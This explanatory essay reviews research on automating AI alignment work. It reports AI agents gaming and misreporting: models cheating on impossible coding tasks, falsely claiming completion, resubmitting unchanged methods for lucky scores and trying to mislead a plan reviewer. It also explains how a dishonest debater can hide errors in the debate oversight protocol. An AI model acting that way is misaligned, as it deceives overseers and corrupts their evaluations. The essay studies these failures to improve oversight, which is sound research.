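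An assessor could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the dependencies easier to follow, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also point to safety engineering, where people map dependencies between pieces of evidence in a network of conditional probabilities. Such a map helps only with dependencies someone has thought of.

### Human research has these faults too

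Bowkis and colleagues concede that human alignment research contains the same kinds of error. People wrote the first natural latents proof and the faulty lemma about sparse polynomials, and human researchers also share assumptions. So the case against automation depends on whether AI makes the problem worse, and they give five reasons to think it will.

One is *optimisation pressure*. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so where people judge badly, it also rewards errors they don't notice. Human scientists also learn to write papers that reviewers like, but training applies this pressure far more directly.

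Agents may also make *alien mistakes*, which reviewers don't expect because people rarely make them. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. An unfamiliar mistake isn't always hard to catch, since a program that searches for giveaway names would find this one.

The third and fourth reasons are about correlation. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce so much research that the connections between results become hard to trace. Reviewers who have to read quickly will also miss more errors.

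Finally, aligning a system far more capable than people may require arguments that people can't follow. This is a serious problem if the argument is about why an experiment on one model is evidence about another, though not necessarily if it is a proof of a theorem, since Lean can check a proof that nobody understands.

These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how AI and human research compare. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. It gives no human rates for comparison, and the authors say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch.

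### Where a theorem enters the assessment

Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a theorem as a *crisp* task, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it. This is true of a proof in Lean but less so of a written proof, and the paper lists convincing but false proofs among the errors current models make.

Machine-checked theory therefore escapes part of the problem, but someone still has to apply the theorem to a real system. Suppose that Lean accepts a proof of

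P(disaster | assumptions hold) ≤ 0.1%,

and that the formal statement has the intended meaning. If there is a 5% chance that the assumptions don't hold for the real system, the law of total probability gives

P(disaster) ≤ 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.1%.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which the theorem does not constrain. A theorem with a bound of one in a million would lower the total only to 5.0%. To lower it further, someone has to learn more about the system, and judging whether they have learned enough is a fuzzy task.

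Choosing which theorem to prove is another. An agent could fill a library with correct theorems about systems that nobody will ever build.

### Debate with a prover and an estimator

*Debate*, a protocol for supervising AI systems, shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Two AI systems argue about a question too complicated for a person to answer. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

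A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding an error where nobody can find it, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, the debate might be about whether a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone has. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but neither can tell which.

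Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, get around it by changing the second debater's job. (Irving is also an author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.) The *estimator* no longer has to find the false claim, only to give sensible probabilities:

1. The *prover* answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
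2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims and states whether the estimator's probability for the whole claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and the protocol draws random answers from these probabilities and combines them. The prover gains if the result tends to differ from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named.
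4. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error.

In the example, the estimator can give a 100% probability that one of the ranges contains a factor while giving each individual range a probability of only 0.1%. The prover has to pick a range without access to the factor's location, so it will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor. The estimator's probability for that range was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing.

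The guarantee has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can secure some reward R whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable (defined below). *Soundness* means that for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about R times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 90% of the time therefore averages at most about 0.9R against that estimator, so it does best by answering correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

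### Stability, and a theorem that had to be corrected

An argument is *ρ-stable* if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. Suppose that an honest prover cites eleven sound studies and a dishonest estimator gives each a 5% chance of being wrong. How much doubt this casts on the conclusion depends on how the argument combines the studies, and on whether the estimator expects them to be wrong together:

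| What the conclusion requires | How the estimator expects studies to be wrong | Doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven are right | One at a time | 55% |
| A majority are right | Independently | 0.0006% |
| A majority are right | All together | 5% |
| A majority are right | Exactly six at a time | 9.2% |

The first and last rows are the worst cases for the two kinds of argument, so ρ is 11 for the chain and 11/6, or about 1.8, for the majority vote. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is divided by ρ in each round. After three rounds it is 1/1,331 for the chain and about 1/6 for the majority vote, so an honest prover with a fragile argument has little to gain by making it.

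The main theorem in the original paper was wrong, and the authors corrected it in July 2026, about a year after publication. They had defined stability by the estimator's *conditional* probabilities, its probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. They should have used its *marginal* probabilities, those for each subclaim on its own.

The estimator in the third row of the table expects that if one study is wrong, they all are. Its marginal probability for each study is off by only 5 points, but its probability that the second study is right given that the first is wrong is 0%, which is off by 100 points. The original definition considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so the theorem missed this case of correlated errors. Under that definition, an estimator with 5% errors could assign a probability of at most 0.0006% to a majority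 vote being wrong, but the estimator in the third row assigns 5%.

The acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. It is unclear how much of the proof Irving formalised. A complete Lean proof of a faithful statement of the false theorem would have been impossible, so full formalisation would have exposed the error.

### What no proof checker can confirm about a debate

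Even a Lean proof of the corrected theorem would leave several assumptions open. Some affect only whether the protocol is useful. An honest prover may lose if it can't answer its own subclaims or its argument isn't stable, but a dishonest one doesn't gain from either failure.

The assumption of independent evidence is different because safety can depend on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a fragile argument stable by replacing each question for the human judge with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Each piece has to be very likely to point to the right answer *whatever the other pieces show*. Lean can check that the vote is reliable if this condition holds, but it can't check whether eleven studies all used the same faulty dataset. The protocol doesn't test for this either, and asking the human judges more questions can't settle it, because someone has to know where the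 evidence came from.

The guarantee also requires training to produce a good enough estimator. The proof shows that one exists, but it uses a procedure that nobody can run because each step needs the true answers. The judgements in the last round must be right too. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes human biases as highly correlated between judges and over time, so polling more people won't remove them. The list also includes the question of whether a debate could settle if evidence is independent. That might work, but this second debate would need trustworthy evidence of its own.

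Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols can handle fuzzy research tasks, because they rely on a person to judge each subclaim correctly and have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated probabilities.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) respond to this argument in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They agree that automation can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, but they consider their own task comparatively safe because a method's success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance.

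Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. For each failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models.

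Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a lack of human guidance doesn't seem to have held them back.

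Another experiment was closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

This is good evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when someone can measure success, but it doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, who expect trouble when nobody can measure it. A blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", but people decided that the benchmark measures deception, and they could be wrong. The paper is more careful and warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

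The study also offers some support for the worry about correlated errors. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training techniques. A hidden flaw in either approach would affect nearly all the methods for that problem. People who had read the same literature might have converged too, but the study has no comparable figure for them.

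Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%), and the paper reports no methods from those runs. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The true rate could be higher, because the model that confirmed the suspected cases was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share the agents' blind spots.

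### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a fuzzier skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They put human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

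The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and almost every model's score was within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. If twenty models had all guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

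Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. So general ability doesn't seem to be enough for this skill.

A model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong, however. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Conversely, a future model that agreed with the experts every time would presumably share their systematic errors, but it would still score perfectly on the benchmark.

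*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers went on to pursue. This score measures agreement with the field, and a whole field can be mistaken, as physicists were about the aether in 1880.

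None of these tests measures how many errors survive review. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Hiding the same kinds of error in human-written and agent-written papers would show whether reviewers miss more of them in the agents' work, but not how often agents make such errors on their own.
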